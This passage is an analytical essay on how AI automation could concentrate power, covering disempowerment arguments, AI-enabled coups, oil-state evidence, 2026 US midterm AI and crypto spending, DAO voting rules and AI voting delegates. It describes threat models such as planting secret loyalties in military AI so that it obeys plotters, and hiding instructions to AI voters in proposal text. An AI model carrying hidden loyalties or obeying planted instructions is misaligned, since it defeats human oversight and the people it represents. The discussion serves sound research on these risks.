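*The Intelligence Curse*, a 2025 collection, argues that states and large companies look after ordinary people because people earn money for them and can threaten their hold on power. A state pays for schools, roads and courts partly because educated and secure citizens pay more tax. If AI did the work more cheaply, that spending would no longer pay for itself, and the state would rely on taxes from AI companies. In 2022, corporate taxes made up an average of 11.5% of government revenue across the countries of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies. A large rise in that share would be an early sign of this shift.

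For this to happen, AI would have to replace people in the army and the civil service as well as in offices and factories. The incentives would also have to overcome laws, elections and habits. *The Intelligence Curse* accepts that institutions are slow to change, but argues from history that incentives shape them in the long run.

Retired people do not fit this argument well. They do little paid work, yet democratic governments spend heavily on their pensions and health care, because they vote and because workers expect to retire one day. In an AI-run economy, people without jobs could still vote, but most of the money to support them would come from owners who never expected to need the payments themselves. Those owners would have more reason to resist paying than today's workers do.

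*Gradual Disempowerment* argues that people influence institutions openly, by voting and choosing what to buy, but also because institutions can't function without human work. Even the cruellest governments in history depended on people, which left those people some influence and helped bring down regimes that failed to meet basic needs. If AI removed that dependence, open influence would weaken too, because a strike achieves nothing if machines can do the job and a boycott achieves little if the customers have no money.

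This can happen without anyone planning it. A company that has people check its AI's decisions may lose business to one that doesn't, and the successful company can then lobby for rules that suit it. The argument rests on the assumptions that AI will become better than people at nearly everything, that anyone who holds back will lose out to competitors, and that people who lose influence over the economy will also have less influence over culture and the state.

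The power might not go to a small group of people, because owners who leave more and more decisions to AI systems could lose control themselves. Better methods for keeping AI obedient to its owners would help prevent this, but they would not reduce the owners' power over everyone else.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of these scenarios, points out that they assume technology advances without interruption while people gradually lose power. But chip factories and power grids need stable government and, for now, many skilled people, so a society with decaying institutions might find it harder to keep improving its AI.

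### Coups without soldiers

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe a faster route, in which a small group uses AI to seize power. A coup has always needed people to carry it out, and any of them might refuse or warn others. If a coup needs 20 commanders and each independently has a 30% chance of refusing, the chance that all of them go along is about 1 in 1,250. If AI systems replace all but three of the commanders, the chance rises to 34%.

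The example exaggerates how much protection the numbers give, because soldiers watch each other and often join whichever side seems to be winning. 80,000 Hours notes that a few battalions have sometimes taken over a country by persuading the rest of the army to stay out of it.

The same guide describes three ways to gain control of enough military AI. A government might train its systems to obey the head of state instead of the law. An AI company's leaders might give the systems a secret loyalty, which those systems could pass on to later ones they help build. Or someone might hack into many systems at once. Each method works only if the armed forces have already given AI enough weapons to defeat the remaining human units, and nobody with similar systems is ready to stop the plotters.

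Software could also make coups harder. *The Intelligence Curse* observes that fewer people would have to agree to an order in an automated army, but that programmers could write limits into the systems' permissions, which might be more reliable than the customs that restrain soldiers. It leaves open which effect would be stronger. According to 80,000 Hours, coups have almost never happened in mature democracies, but their armies were made up of people who could refuse orders, so that record offers limited reassurance about automated ones.

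Even a successful coup would give the group control of only one government. The group would still face other countries, although the lead in AI that made the coup possible might also help against them.

### Evidence from oil states

Oil states come closest to a real test, because their governments can live on income that requires few workers. *The Intelligence Curse* compares Oman and Equatorial Guinea, using research by Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Both countries had resource income of slightly over $8,000 per person from 1995 to 2014, and in each, one autocrat had ruled since the 1970s. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109, and the president's circle kept most of the money.

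Eibl and Hertog think rulers of oil-rich countries generally prefer to keep the oil income, but share it when they fear a revolt. By their account, Oman's people gained from oil they weren't needed to produce only because they could still threaten the ruler who controlled it.

Whether wealth becomes political power also depends on existing institutions. *The Intelligence Curse* cites a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most states became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. Norway had been a stable democracy since 1905 and had an honest civil service before it found oil. Its oil fund is now worth over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 per citizen.

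Other political scientists doubt that oil harms democracy at all. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo objected that earlier studies mostly compared oil states with other countries, which may have differed in many ways before anyone found oil. Haber and Menaldo instead followed countries over time, some since 1800, and tested whether each became less democratic as it relied more on oil and minerals. They found no such pattern in the long run, and some signs of the opposite.

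Jørgen Andersen and Michael Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that looking at the long period as a whole obscures a turning point. Until the 1970s, foreign companies took much of the profit from oil in developing countries. Governments then nationalised the industry or demanded a far larger share, and Andersen and Ross find that oil made transitions to democracy less likely after that. If they are right, oil money protected autocrats once the state controlled it, which is a reason to doubt that a government takeover would solve the problem of rich AI owners.

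Existing institutions probably matter for AI too, which is fairly good news for the United States and Europe because they already have elections and courts. But Norway is an imperfect model because oil provides only about 30% of its government's revenue, so the state still depends heavily on people who work and pay taxes. Oil states also need human soldiers, police and officials, and their oil will eventually run out. A government funded by AI might face none of these constraints.

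### Whose preferences become American law?

Wealthy people may get the laws they want long before anyone's work becomes unnecessary. Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page tested this in *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), using 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002 about possible changes in American federal policy. They checked whether the government made each change within four years, then compared the results with what people at the middle and at the 90th percentile of the income distribution wanted, and with which side the main interest groups took.

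"Testing Theories of American Politics" (Gilens and Page, 2014) compared how affluent people, middle-income people and interest groups influence US government policy. When the analysis included all three, the views of middle-income people made almost no difference. The government adopted about 45% of the changes that four-fifths of affluent people favoured, but only 18% of those that one-fifth favoured. Interest groups also had a substantial effect.

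The result does not prove that America was an oligarchy, although it became famous as proof of that. Omar Bashir argued in 2015 that the statistical test tends to greatly underestimate the influence of middle-income people, because their views are so similar to those of the affluent. Peter Enns pointed out the same year that, because of this similarity, middle-income people often get the policies they want whether or not policymakers listen to them.

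*When Do the Rich Win?* (2017), by J. Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien, examines policy questions on which the affluent and people in the middle disagreed. Majorities of the two groups were on the same side of about 90% of all the questions. On the remaining 185, the affluent got the outcome they wanted 53% of the time and people in the middle 47%. That is close to an even split, but the questions cover only proposals that pollsters thought worth asking about. Like DAO voting records, they leave out ideas that powerful people stopped early.

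The study is also a poor guide to AI fortunes because most people at the 90th percentile live on salaries from jobs such as dentistry, not on great wealth. If AI replaced professionals, they might want much the same things as others who had lost their jobs. The important disagreement would then be with a far smaller group of owners, whom ordinary surveys barely reach.

### What AI and crypto money bought in 2026

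The American elections of November 2026 show more directly what those owners can buy. The Tillman Act bars companies from giving money to federal candidates, but they can give unlimited amounts to super PACs, which campaign without coordinating with the candidates they support. AI and cryptocurrency super PACs spent about $250 million, and Democrats won both houses of Congress.

NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* gives figures for the two main AI networks, which had opposing goals. Fairshake, the largest crypto network, published its own success rate.

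| | Fairshake | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prominent backers | The crypto industry | The investor Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman | Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and other AI safety advocates |
| Aim | Rules that favour crypto | Light federal regulation of AI | Stricter regulation of AI |
| Spending | $154.5 million to $166 million | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
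| Wins | 86 of 93 races | 41 of 48 candidates, with two races uncalled | 10 of 17 candidates |

The win rates mostly reflect which races the networks chose. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) found that Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was a clear or likely favourite, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. About half of its money went to candidates who lost. Small donations to near-certain winners may still earn some goodwill, and they make the committee look stronger than it is.

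Fairshake's worst defeat was in Ohio, where the Democrat Sherrod Brown won a Senate seat even though the crypto industry spent about $64 million to defeat him, nearly five times what it spent on any other race. White's *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (2026) reports that the side backed by AI or crypto money lost nine of the first twelve competitive races with a result. In Texas, Elon Musk spent roughly $224 million supporting Republicans who then lost nearly all the statewide races, according to Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler's *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (2026).

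These defeats are good evidence that a rich industry can't simply buy the Congress it wants, but they don't prove that the money had no effect. Some of the losers might have lost by more without it. Committees spend most where they fear losing, and this was a bad year for Republicans, who received $125.5 million of the crypto money compared with $45 million for Democrats, according to White's *A crypto and AI money guide to election night* (2026).

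#### Who spent against whom

AI industry groups also spent heavily against each other. Their most expensive fight was over Alex Bores, the author of New York's AI regulation law, who ran in a Democratic primary for a House seat in Manhattan. Public First spent $15 million supporting him and Leading the Future spent $8 million opposing him, and he lost. In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, Sledge (2026) counts $21.3 million from election filings, about two-fifths of what the two networks spent on primaries.

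Public First had more success in Colorado, where it spent $600,000 against the Republican Gabe Evans. Evans lost to Manny Rutinel, who had written the state's AI law. In North Carolina, Leading the Future spent $509,000 to help Laurie Buckhout win her Republican primary. The Guardrails Alliance, which describes itself as a group of workers and activists, then spent $612,000 against her in the general election, and she lost.

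Most of the money for stricter rules still came from people with AI or technology fortunes. Anthropic gave millions of dollars to a nonprofit linked to Public First, on condition that the nonprofit didn't spend it on elections. Everyone else is better off when rich groups compete than when one has no opponent, because rivals have a reason to expose each other. But both networks promote AI, and voters who wanted far less of it had no comparable fund.

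Opponents of AI had support among voters. Two-thirds of voters told an exit poll that AI would do society more harm than good, and 43 cities voted to restrict new data centres. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that opposition to data centres helped decide important races. Sledge found that by late October the AI networks had put only 5% of their direct spending into contested general elections.

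Political spending seems to have more effect in primaries, where fewer people vote. White counted $48.5 million of crypto spending in competitive primaries and runoffs, of which $30.8 million backed winners. In competitive general elections, Fairshake got the result it wanted in only one race of four. The committees may, however, have chosen stronger candidates in the primaries. Low turnout also gives a large token holder's votes more power.

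#### From winning seats to getting rules

Some winning candidates disagreed with their backers. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who won the race for governor of Florida and then supported state AI regulations that the network's funders oppose.

The crypto industry also failed to get the law it most wanted. IBTimes UK's *'They're F**ked'* reports that the CLARITY Act, which would have set rules for crypto markets, stalled in September because it lacked the 60 Senate votes it needed. Senator Elizabeth Warren, one of the industry's harshest critics, is now likely to lead the Banking Committee. But an industry policy executive says at least 50 of the incoming lawmakers are sympathetic to crypto.

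The 60-vote rule helps anyone who wants to prevent a law. After the election, Leading the Future's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, warned supporters of AI regulation that they couldn't pass it without 60 senators. An AI company that already benefits from weak rules only needs enough senators to block a change, not control of Congress, much as a large holder can block changes in a DAO with a high quorum. This advantage would carry over to an AI-run economy unless the Senate changed its rules.

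Fear of these committees may also affect lawmakers who never face their advertisements. If a senator drops a bill because she doesn't want Fairshake to spend $60 million against her, the effect won't be visible in election results. White thinks Brown's victory has made such threats much less frightening, but the committees could still make new ones. Grigera Naón (2026), in *Crypto PACs spent $170 million on the midterms*, reports that they had raised roughly $260 million, which leaves about $90 million unspent.

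Employees also restrained an owner in a small way after the Bores race. Brockman backed out of giving Leading the Future another $25 million amid strong objections from OpenAI's staff. He had reason to listen because OpenAI needed them, and he would have less reason if AI systems could do their jobs.

Voters might also lose some of their advantage. 80,000 Hours warns that AI could develop too quickly for elections held every few years to have much influence over it, and that misinformation could distort the voting. In 2026 people could see a data centre going up nearby and vote about it a few months later. They would find it much harder to judge a decision made inside an AI company, especially if they relied on that company's product to explain it.

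### The power to disrupt

Trammell and Patel are less worried that people will lose political power along with their jobs. They argue that power can come from being able to destroy things as well as from being needed to produce them. AI may help more people cause enormous damage, for instance with an engineered virus, so the rich could still have reason to keep everyone else reasonably content. Trammell and Patel also compare political power to physical fitness, which used to be a by-product of work. People without physical jobs can still stay fit through deliberate effort, and maintaining democracy might take deliberate effort too.

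They add that redistribution should become politically easier while democracy lasts. Governments would no longer need to let people keep most of their earnings to encourage hard work, and voters tend to see inherited wealth as less deserved than wages.

The Omani case supports the idea that a credible threat can get people a share of income they don't help to produce. But Oman's rulers feared an organised revolt, which concessions could end. Someone with a virus can threaten everybody, including people no more powerful than they are, and paying them encourages others to make the same threat. Citizens who feared such attacks might support more surveillance, which would strengthen whoever ran it.

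*The Intelligence Curse* also predicts that AI will make revolts easier to detect and that cheap drones will make them easier to defeat. Nobody yet knows whether AI will help attackers or defenders more. If it helps defenders more, an autocrat could take back concessions like Oman's as soon as he felt safe.

The history of inequality gives some support to the pessimists. *The Intelligence Curse* cites Walter Scheidel's *The Great Leveler*, which attributes every large fall in inequality to total war, revolution, state collapse or a pandemic. Two of these causes reduced inequality partly by making ordinary people more valuable. Plagues raised wages by making workers scarce, and governments fighting total wars had to win the cooperation of millions of soldiers and factory workers. Neither effect would be as strong if machines did the fighting and the work.

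### When the state is stronger than the owner

Governments have ruined or humbled some of the world's richest people. In 2003 Russian police arrested Mikhail Khodorkovsky, the country's richest man, who ran the oil company Yukos and had been funding opposition parties. The authorities sent Yukos enormous tax bills and auctioned its main production business, which ended up with the state oil company Rosneft. Khodorkovsky spent ten years in prison.

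China's government used gentler methods against Jack Ma, the founder of the payments company Ant Group. In October 2020 he publicly criticised financial regulators. The next month, two days before trading was due to begin, the regulators stopped Ant's share offering, which would have been the largest in history. In 2023 Ma agreed to give up control of Ant, and his share of the votes fell from more than half to about 6%.

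These cases are strong evidence that wealth alone doesn't protect an owner from a determined state. They are weaker evidence of how often states win, because an owner who quietly gets a regulation changed seldom becomes famous for it. Neither man commanded an armed force or ran systems that the government needed for its own defence, but the owner of a leading AI company might run such systems.

An AI company would be easy for a government to attack in some respects, because its data centres are large, can't move and need a lot of electricity. The government could surround them or turn off the power. It would find it harder to get useful work out of them if the company locked the model files or its engineers refused to help. A government can also seize only what is in its own territory, and many countries use AI that runs on American machines.

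When a government stops an owner from gaining power, that power may pass to officials rather than to the public. When Rosneft got Yukos's oil fields, one of Vladimir Putin's closest aides chaired its board, so income and influence that had belonged to a rival of the government now strengthened the people running it. Ma lost control of Ant, but Chinese citizens gained no say in how officials regulate the company. Officials can also entrench themselves more thoroughly than most owners because they write the laws and command the police.

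The boundary between owners and officials may also blur. In a fictional scenario from 80,000 Hours, the American government puts all AI development under a secret council to keep ahead of China. The leading company gets three of the nine seats and supplies the council's security and AI advisers. Within a few years, its executives steer the council's decisions through the advice their systems give. The story is only an illustration, but many governments already buy software they can't fully inspect.

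State power is safer when somebody can overrule the officials who use it. In April 1952 President Harry Truman seized most of America's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. The companies sued, and in June the Supreme Court ruled that he had no authority to do so. He returned the mills the same day, and the steelworkers then went on strike for more than seven weeks. A president who seized automated data centres might still lose in court, but no workers could strike if he ignored the ruling.

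## Trials of voting rules meant to limit large holders

A token network has to restrain its large holders mainly through its own voting rules. Designers have tried to make extra votes expensive, give more weight to people who commit their tokens for longer, and let other groups veto decisions. Many of these rules fail against someone who can open enough accounts.

### Quadratic voting

Under quadratic voting, n votes cost n² tokens, so ten votes cost 100 tokens. A holder with 10,000 times as many tokens as another can therefore cast only 100 times as many votes. Some DAOs count the square root of each balance without making voters spend the tokens.

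*Nash Equilibria for Quadratic Voting* (2014), by Steven Lalley and Glen Weyl, gives the reason for using squares. The last of n votes costs about 2n. If a result is worth v dollars to a voter and each vote has a chance p of deciding it, she buys votes until

2n = pv, which is the same as n = pv/2

Someone who cares three times as much therefore buys three times as many votes. If p is the same for everyone, the side with more at stake wins. Lalley and Weyl point out that p differs between voters, but that it is nearly the same for almost any two voters in a large electorate.

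This theory is about how much people care, and it doesn't limit the influence of wealth. If voters pay in money, a company that stands to gain $1 million buys 100,000 times as many votes as a user who stands to lose $10. *One Man, One Bid* (Goeree and Zhang, 2016) adds a rebate that gives each voter the average of what the others paid. The rebate partly compensates the losers, but the company still wins the vote.

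In *Storable Votes and Quadratic Voting*, Casella and Sanchez (2019) surveyed two samples of Californians about four initiatives prepared for the state's 2016 ballot, then used the answers to simulate 10,000 sets of elections per sample. Compared with majority voting, quadratic voting let minorities win more often and left voters better off on average. It did better on both measures than storable votes, which people can save on one question to use on another. But it also produced more wins by minorities who had less at stake than the majority they beat.

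Colorado's House Democrats tried quadratic voting in 2019, giving each member 100 tokens to spend on the bills they favoured. An equal-pay bill came first with 60 votes. Like the California study, this trial gave equal budgets to people whose identities were known. Such trials can show that the rule reflects how much people care, but not that it restrains someone who owns a thousand times as much as everyone else.

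When an account's votes equal the square root of its tokens, a large holder can gain votes by splitting her tokens across accounts. With 10,000 tokens in one account, she has 100 votes. If she spreads them evenly over 100 accounts, each account has 10 votes and she has 1,000 in total. In general, T tokens split evenly over k accounts give √(kT) votes, so with 10,000 accounts she has one vote per token again.

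Shareholders split their holdings to get around voting limits long before blockchains existed. In the 1760s, anyone with at least £500 of East India Company stock had one vote, however much they owned. Before the 1763 election of directors, Robert Clive spread about £100,000 of stock among his friends, enough for 200 votes. He still lost, partly because his opponents were doing the same. In 1767 Parliament required people to hold their stock for six months before voting, and in 1773 it extended the wait to a year.

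Gitcoin uses a related rule to divide a matching fund among projects. Before any scaling to fit the fund, a project's total is the square of the sum of the square roots of its donations. A project gets $10,000 if a hundred people give $1 each, but only $100 if one person gives $100. The rule rewards broad support, but it also rewards fake donors and coordinated groups. *Fair Decisions through Plurality* (2025) studies a version that gives less weight to agreement among closely connected donors. Gitcoin used this version for a year and a half, and the study reports fairer and more efficient results, though still far from ideal in many cases. The same adjustment could work for quadratic voting if the network can tell who is connected to whom.

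### Proof of personhood

A proof of personhood checks that an account belongs to one distinct person. With a reliable one, a network could apply the square root to each person's tokens instead of each account's, or give each person one vote.

The main methods for stopping one person from using many accounts rely on biometrics, identity documents, endorsements or tests. World, a project co-founded by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, scans people's irises to check that nobody registers twice. Other services read the chip in a passport. Proof of Humanity asks for a video, a deposit and an endorsement from an existing member, and lets others challenge the application. Idena makes all its members solve puzzles at the same time, so that one person can't keep up with many accounts. Software can also look for fake accounts after registration, and *DAO-enabled decentralized physical AI* (2026)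 describes an AI method that searches a DAO's voting network for them.

Even tiny error rates matter for biometric checks, because the system must compare each newcomer with everybody already registered. Suppose two different people's scans match by mistake once in a billion comparisons. A newcomer to a network of 10 million people would have about a 1% chance of being wrongly rejected. With a billion members, the chance would be about 63%. The designers could require a closer match, but then more people could register twice.

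Even a perfect scanner can't detect that a real person has sold her account. In 2023 journalists found World accounts on sale in China for about $30. At that price, the holder with 10,000 tokens could buy 99 more accounts for about $3,000 and multiply her votes by ten. A 2024 study of Idena by Puja Ohlhaver and colleagues found that operators had paid people to pass the tests and then controlled their accounts. Eventually a few operators ran a large share of the network. Secret ballots make ordinary vote buying harder, but they don't help when the buyer has the seller's key and can cast the vote himself.

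Whoever issues the credentials also gains power, because they can turn real people away or invent false ones. Buterin has warned that the maker of a scanning device could build in a hidden way to register people who don't exist. If a government issues the credentials, officials can withhold passports from their opponents.

Identity checks can also deter honest voters, as at Goldfinch, where almost nobody registers. Pahari and colleagues found much higher registration at Nexus Mutual, which offers a form of insurance and requires the check before anyone can hold its tokens. Holders have registered 72% of the tokens. People seem more willing to prove who they are when they get something besides a vote. Neither case tests one person, one vote, since both DAOs weight votes by tokens.

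### Votes that grow with time

At Curve, someone who locks up 1,000 tokens for four years gets 1,000 votes, while someone who locks them up for one year gets 250. The votes shrink as the unlocking date approaches, so a holder has to keep renewing the lock to maintain full influence.

Locking has worked well against sudden raids but poorly against concentration. Curve's votes also determine which of its markets receive extra rewards, so the votes are valuable to other projects. Han and colleagues describe how Yearn, StakeDAO and Convex competed to lock up as many tokens as they could, in what became known as the Curve Wars. Convex gathered more than half of Curve's votes, and Pahari and colleagues found that it also held 46% of the votes at Frax, which issues a digital dollar.

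The rule was meant to give power to people who couldn't sell quickly. Most of that power has instead gone to Convex, an intermediary whose customers receive substitute tokens that they can sell at any time, though often at a large discount.

A shorter lock might avoid this. In six of the DAOs that Pahari and colleagues studied, holders only have to wait, typically for a week or two, to withdraw their tokens, and the tokens carry no votes during the wait. That is long enough to stop an attacker from buying votes for a day, and it gives holders less reason than a longer lock would to hand their tokens to somebody else.

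In conviction voting, support for a proposal counts for more the longer a holder keeps her tokens behind it. If support took three days to reach half of its full weight, votes that arrived 34 minutes before the deadline would count for about 0.5% of their full weight, so the late surge that won Humpy's third vote at Compound would have had almost no effect. A large holder can still win by committing early, but this gives her opponents time to notice.

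### Vetoes and second chambers

A delay is more useful if the people at risk can act during it. Lido, which stakes Ether for its customers, introduced a rule called dual governance in 2025. Lido's token holders still vote, but customers can object by locking up the receipts for their deposits. Once the objectors have 1% of deposits, the usual wait of several days before a decision takes effect starts to lengthen, up to 45 days. If they reach 10% and keep objecting, Lido can't carry out decisions until they have withdrawn their Ether.

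A large token holder could therefore win a vote and still be unable to trap customers. But the rule protects customers' right to leave more than it gives them a say in how Lido develops. Many customers keep their receipts at exchanges or in lending programs, which may not object on their behalf. A large depositor could also threaten a veto to hold up a change that would help everybody else. How well the veto works is hard to measure, because the threat of it may stop people from making bad proposals.

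Optimism, a network that processes transactions cheaply for Ethereum users, has two voting chambers. Votes in the Token House are weighted by tokens, but each member of the Citizens' House has one vote. The citizens can veto some of the Token House's decisions, and in a funding round that ended in January 2024 they distributed 30 million tokens among about 500 projects.

A rich holder can't go to an exchange and buy votes in Optimism's second chamber, the Citizens' House, though she can lobby its citizens. Deciding who becomes a citizen is the harder problem. The Optimism Foundation chose many of the early citizens and helped set the later criteria, so some power moved from large holders to the foundation.

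### Paying and capping delegates

Some DAOs pay delegates to vote. Arbitrum, another network built on Ethereum, has offered active delegates several thousand dollars a month, depending partly on how often they vote and explain their votes. This can lead delegates to vote more often, but it does nothing about tokens whose owners never chose a delegate. Delegates may also hesitate to oppose the large holders who vote on their pay.

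Turnout could be much higher. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) cites a study that found average participation of 6.3%, with the top tenth of voters controlling 76.2% of the votes. People who managed proposals also earned 9.5% more than the market around the time those proposals appeared. This suggests that some traded on inside knowledge, which paying delegates wouldn't stop.

A limit on how many votes one delegate may hold would spread votes more widely if delegates couldn't open second accounts. The blockchain Cardano reduces the rewards of staking pools above a certain size, but large operators similarly avoid this limit by running several pools.

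### AI programs that vote

An AI program can read every proposal, which removes one of the main reasons small holders don't vote. According to *DAO-enabled decentralized physical AI*, agents on the UOMI Network already cast votes for token holders under rules fixed in advance.

AI delegates could considerably weaken a large holder by raising turnout among small holders. Suppose she owns 20% of the tokens and everyone else opposes her. If the owners of a tenth of the other tokens vote, they have only 8% of all tokens and she wins. If AI delegates raise that turnout to 60%, the opposing voters have 48% and can outvote her. But this helps small holders only if the delegates vote as those holders would.

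#### How well do they match people?

*DAO-AI* (Capponi, Gliozzo and colleagues, 2025) tested an AI voter on 3,383 past proposals from eight DAOs. It picked the winning option 92.5% of the time, compared with 76.6% for the average human who voted regularly. But most of these proposals were easy to predict, since the winning option received 94% of the votes on average.

On the 156 proposals where the winner had 60% or less, the program was right only 54.2% of the time. When there were just two options, it was right 58.1% of the time, not much better than a coin toss. Its choices in these close votes had the support of 67% of voters but only 45% of tokens on average, so they were closer to the views of small holders than large ones. But its instructions were to choose whatever would most help the DAO grow, so the test can't show whether it could represent a particular member.

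Gudiño-Rosero (2026), in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, comes closer to testing that. He used choices that 267 Brazilians made in 2022 between pairs of policies from the two main presidential candidates' programmes. He trained six models on half of the participants and used the models to predict the other half's choices from facts such as age, education and political views. The four best were right 69% to 77% of the time. All six were less accurate for conservatives and people without a degree. These are old models, and a delegate given its owner's past votes might do better.

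When delegates misjudge what members want, errors that favor one side are more dangerous than a larger number of random errors. Suppose 45% of members support a proposal, so it should fail. If delegates misjudge 30% of the members on each side, support appears to be 48% and the proposal still fails. If they instead judge every supporter correctly but mistake a fifth of the opponents for supporters, they are right about 89% of members, yet the proposal passes with 56%.

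#### When many delegates think alike

AI delegates do seem to lean the same way. *Persona-driven Simulation of Voting Behavior in the European Parliament* (2025) found a centre-left bias in models that tried to vote as members of the Parliament would. *From Delegates to Trustees* (Fulay, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) had several models vote on behalf of 100 invented Americans on issues where experts disagree. When GPT-4o predicted how each person would vote, 63% of its answers matched the opinion it gave when representing nobody. When it judged what would be best for the person in the long term, 83% matched.

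Across the models, the same change raised average support for more immigration from 59% to 92%. The votes of Republicans and people on low incomes shifted most. On questions where experts largely agree, such as cutting carbon emissions, judging long-term interests moved votes towards the experts' view. An owner might welcome that, but she would also be letting the model decide questions of values for her.

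Real users' agents also tend to sound alike. *Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) studied a public website where AI agents interview people and then take part in discussions for them. Opinions that agents wrote without consulting their users had an average similarity of 0.745, on a scale where 1 means the same. Opinions written after an interview on the topic averaged 0.649, though there were only 33 of them. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same phrase.

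Agents that people ran on their own systems, probably with a wider range of models, were just as similar, at 0.747, so having several suppliers may not restore much variety. Users could correct their agents at any time, and the website sent weekly emails asking them to review their agents' actions, but only 8 of 91 users ever revised an opinion.

In the example of the large holder, suppose that half of the 48% comes from delegates built on one company's model. That company could sway 24% of all tokens, more than the large holder owns, without buying any. If its model favoured her, deliberately or by accident, she would win by 44% to 24%. An outsider might also sway these votes by hiding instructions to AI voters in a proposal's text. Gudiño-Rosero studies how such attacks can suppress some views and amplify others in AI systems that help groups reach agreement.

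According to *Toward Web 4.0*, no DAO limits the share of votes that AI agents may control. *QOC DAO* (2025) proposes removing human review, so that the agents' scores become the final decision, and describes the result as unbiased. The experiments with voting models give little reason to expect unbiased decisions. It would be sensible to show owners how their delegates intend to vote and give them a few days to object, though Habermolt's experience suggests that few would look.

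### Company shares and AI systems

Some of these remedies could work for company shares. Several large fund managers already let savers choose among ready-made voting policies, but only 2% of eligible investors joined Vanguard's pilot, according to *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* (Fulay, Demir and colleagues, 2025). The paper proposes giving each saver an AI delegate and weighting each vote by the money invested. It also discusses an assembly of about 150 randomly chosen investors who would write guidelines for the fund manager. Either could make a fund's votes better reflect its savers' wishes, although Mark Zuckerberg could still outvote every fund at Meta.

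Some companies already give shareholders more votes for holding their shares longer. Since 2014, French law has by default given double votes to registered shares in listed companies held by the same person for two years. This helps long-term savers against short-term raiders, but it also helps founders, who seldom sell. A company could enforce a square-root rule more easily than a blockchain can, because a company can demand to know who its shareholders are. But founders who already control the votes would have to agree to the rule.

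A second chamber may be easier to introduce, because it can block particular decisions without changing anyone's shares. Anthropic's trust, which elects most of the board, is a partial example. An AI company could let a users' chamber delay changes to its models' instructions, except in emergencies.

*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) finds that people have explored community votes on how AI systems should behave but haven't put them into practice. Combining the values of very different people is hard, and AI companies aren't built to share decisions with outsiders.

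Facebook's experience suggests how such a vote might go. In 2012 it asked its users to vote on policy changes, including one that would end user votes. About 670,000 people voted and 88% of them opposed the changes, but the result was binding only if 30% of Facebook's billion users took part, so the company went ahead. AI delegates voting on users' behalf might have raised turnout enough. But if an AI company's users voted through the company's own model, the company could influence the result of a binding vote.

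## Taxes and public funds for AI wealth

New voting rules help only where the people in control accept them. A government can go further and change who owns a company or who gets its profits. People who propose this usually want to share the income from AI, so that everyone can live well even if wages fall, and to share control of AI, so that a few owners can't decide alone what it does.

A policy can share the money from AI without sharing control, or the reverse. If a government took 90% of Meta's profits and sent everybody a cheque, Mark Zuckerberg would still choose the directors. Giving every citizen a vote at Meta but no dividend could let citizens run the company but leave them poor.

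### A progressive tax on capital

Trammell and Patel want governments to tax capital at rates that rise steeply with a person's wealth. Taxing what the rich spend would have much the same effect, since owners eventually spend what they invest. But if owners expected a later government to cut this tax, they could delay spending until then.

Trammell and Patel also see little point in keeping private property in an automated economy unless it keeps power in many hands, which requires many people to own capital. If people needed only an income, the state could own all the capital and share out the proceeds. To spread power too, the tax revenue would have to reach people as assets they keep, as well as money they spend.

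A tax on market value can leave founders in control of a company if voting rights are separate from rights to profits. Anthropic's Class F share earns no profits, so it might have little taxable value. The founders could sell ordinary shares to pay the tax and still outvote everyone else.

Trammell and Patel would tax large inheritances especially heavily and add to small ones, perhaps starting with a payment to every baby. About half of what people leave to their heirs is money they didn't live long enough to spend, so an inheritance tax should do less to discourage saving than a tax on the living. They also suggest making rich people spend a minimum share of their wealth each year, as American foundations must, so that the most patient savers' wealth can't outgrow everyone else's.

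Land is attractive to tax because its owners can't move it abroad. But natural resources account for only about 5% of world income, and nobody would want to own land if the tax exceeded the rent. A land tax could therefore fund a modest budget but couldn't contain inequality that comes from robots and software.

### Why the tax would have to be international

People care a lot about which country they live in and much less about where their investments are. Suppose an investor has equal capital in two countries, and one raises its tax. She leaves her existing machines where they are but puts all her new investment in the other country. If capital earns 5% a year and she reinvests everything, the low-tax country has twice as much of her capital as the high-tax one after about eight years. If capital earns 100% a year, this takes about seven months.

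Full automation would make capital easier to move. Robot factories wouldn't need to be near skilled workers, and equipment would become obsolete faster, so owners would replace more of it each year and could install the replacements in another country. Today other countries can punish a tax haven with little harm to themselves because its economy is small. Trammell and Patel warn that if capital alone drove growth, the haven might outgrow the countries trying to punish it.

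Trammell and Patel have some hope that AI systems could monitor a tax agreement and commit governments to enforcing it. The record without such systems is discouraging. In 2021 more than 130 countries agreed on a minimum corporate tax of 15%, and in January 2026 they agreed to exempt American multinationals from its main provisions. That tax was much lower than the one Trammell and Patel have in mind.

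### Would workers end up paying?

Even a worldwide tax could lead people to save less. Albrecht argues that if a tax pushes savers' return below the minimum they require, they spend their money instead of investing it. Companies then have fewer machines, which raises what each machine earns before tax until savers get their old after-tax return back. Wages fall because each worker has less equipment.

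The earlier example with an elasticity of 2 shows how large this effect could be. Investors who needed 15% a year stopped at about 33 units of capital per worker. Now add an annual tax of 1% on the value of all capital:

| | No tax | Investors insist on the same return after tax | Investors save just as much anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital per worker | 33 | 21 | 33 |
| Wage | 1.71 | 1.45 | 1.71 |
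| Tax raised, per worker | 0 | 0.21 | 0.33 |
| Wage plus tax raised | 1.71 | 1.66 | 2.04 |

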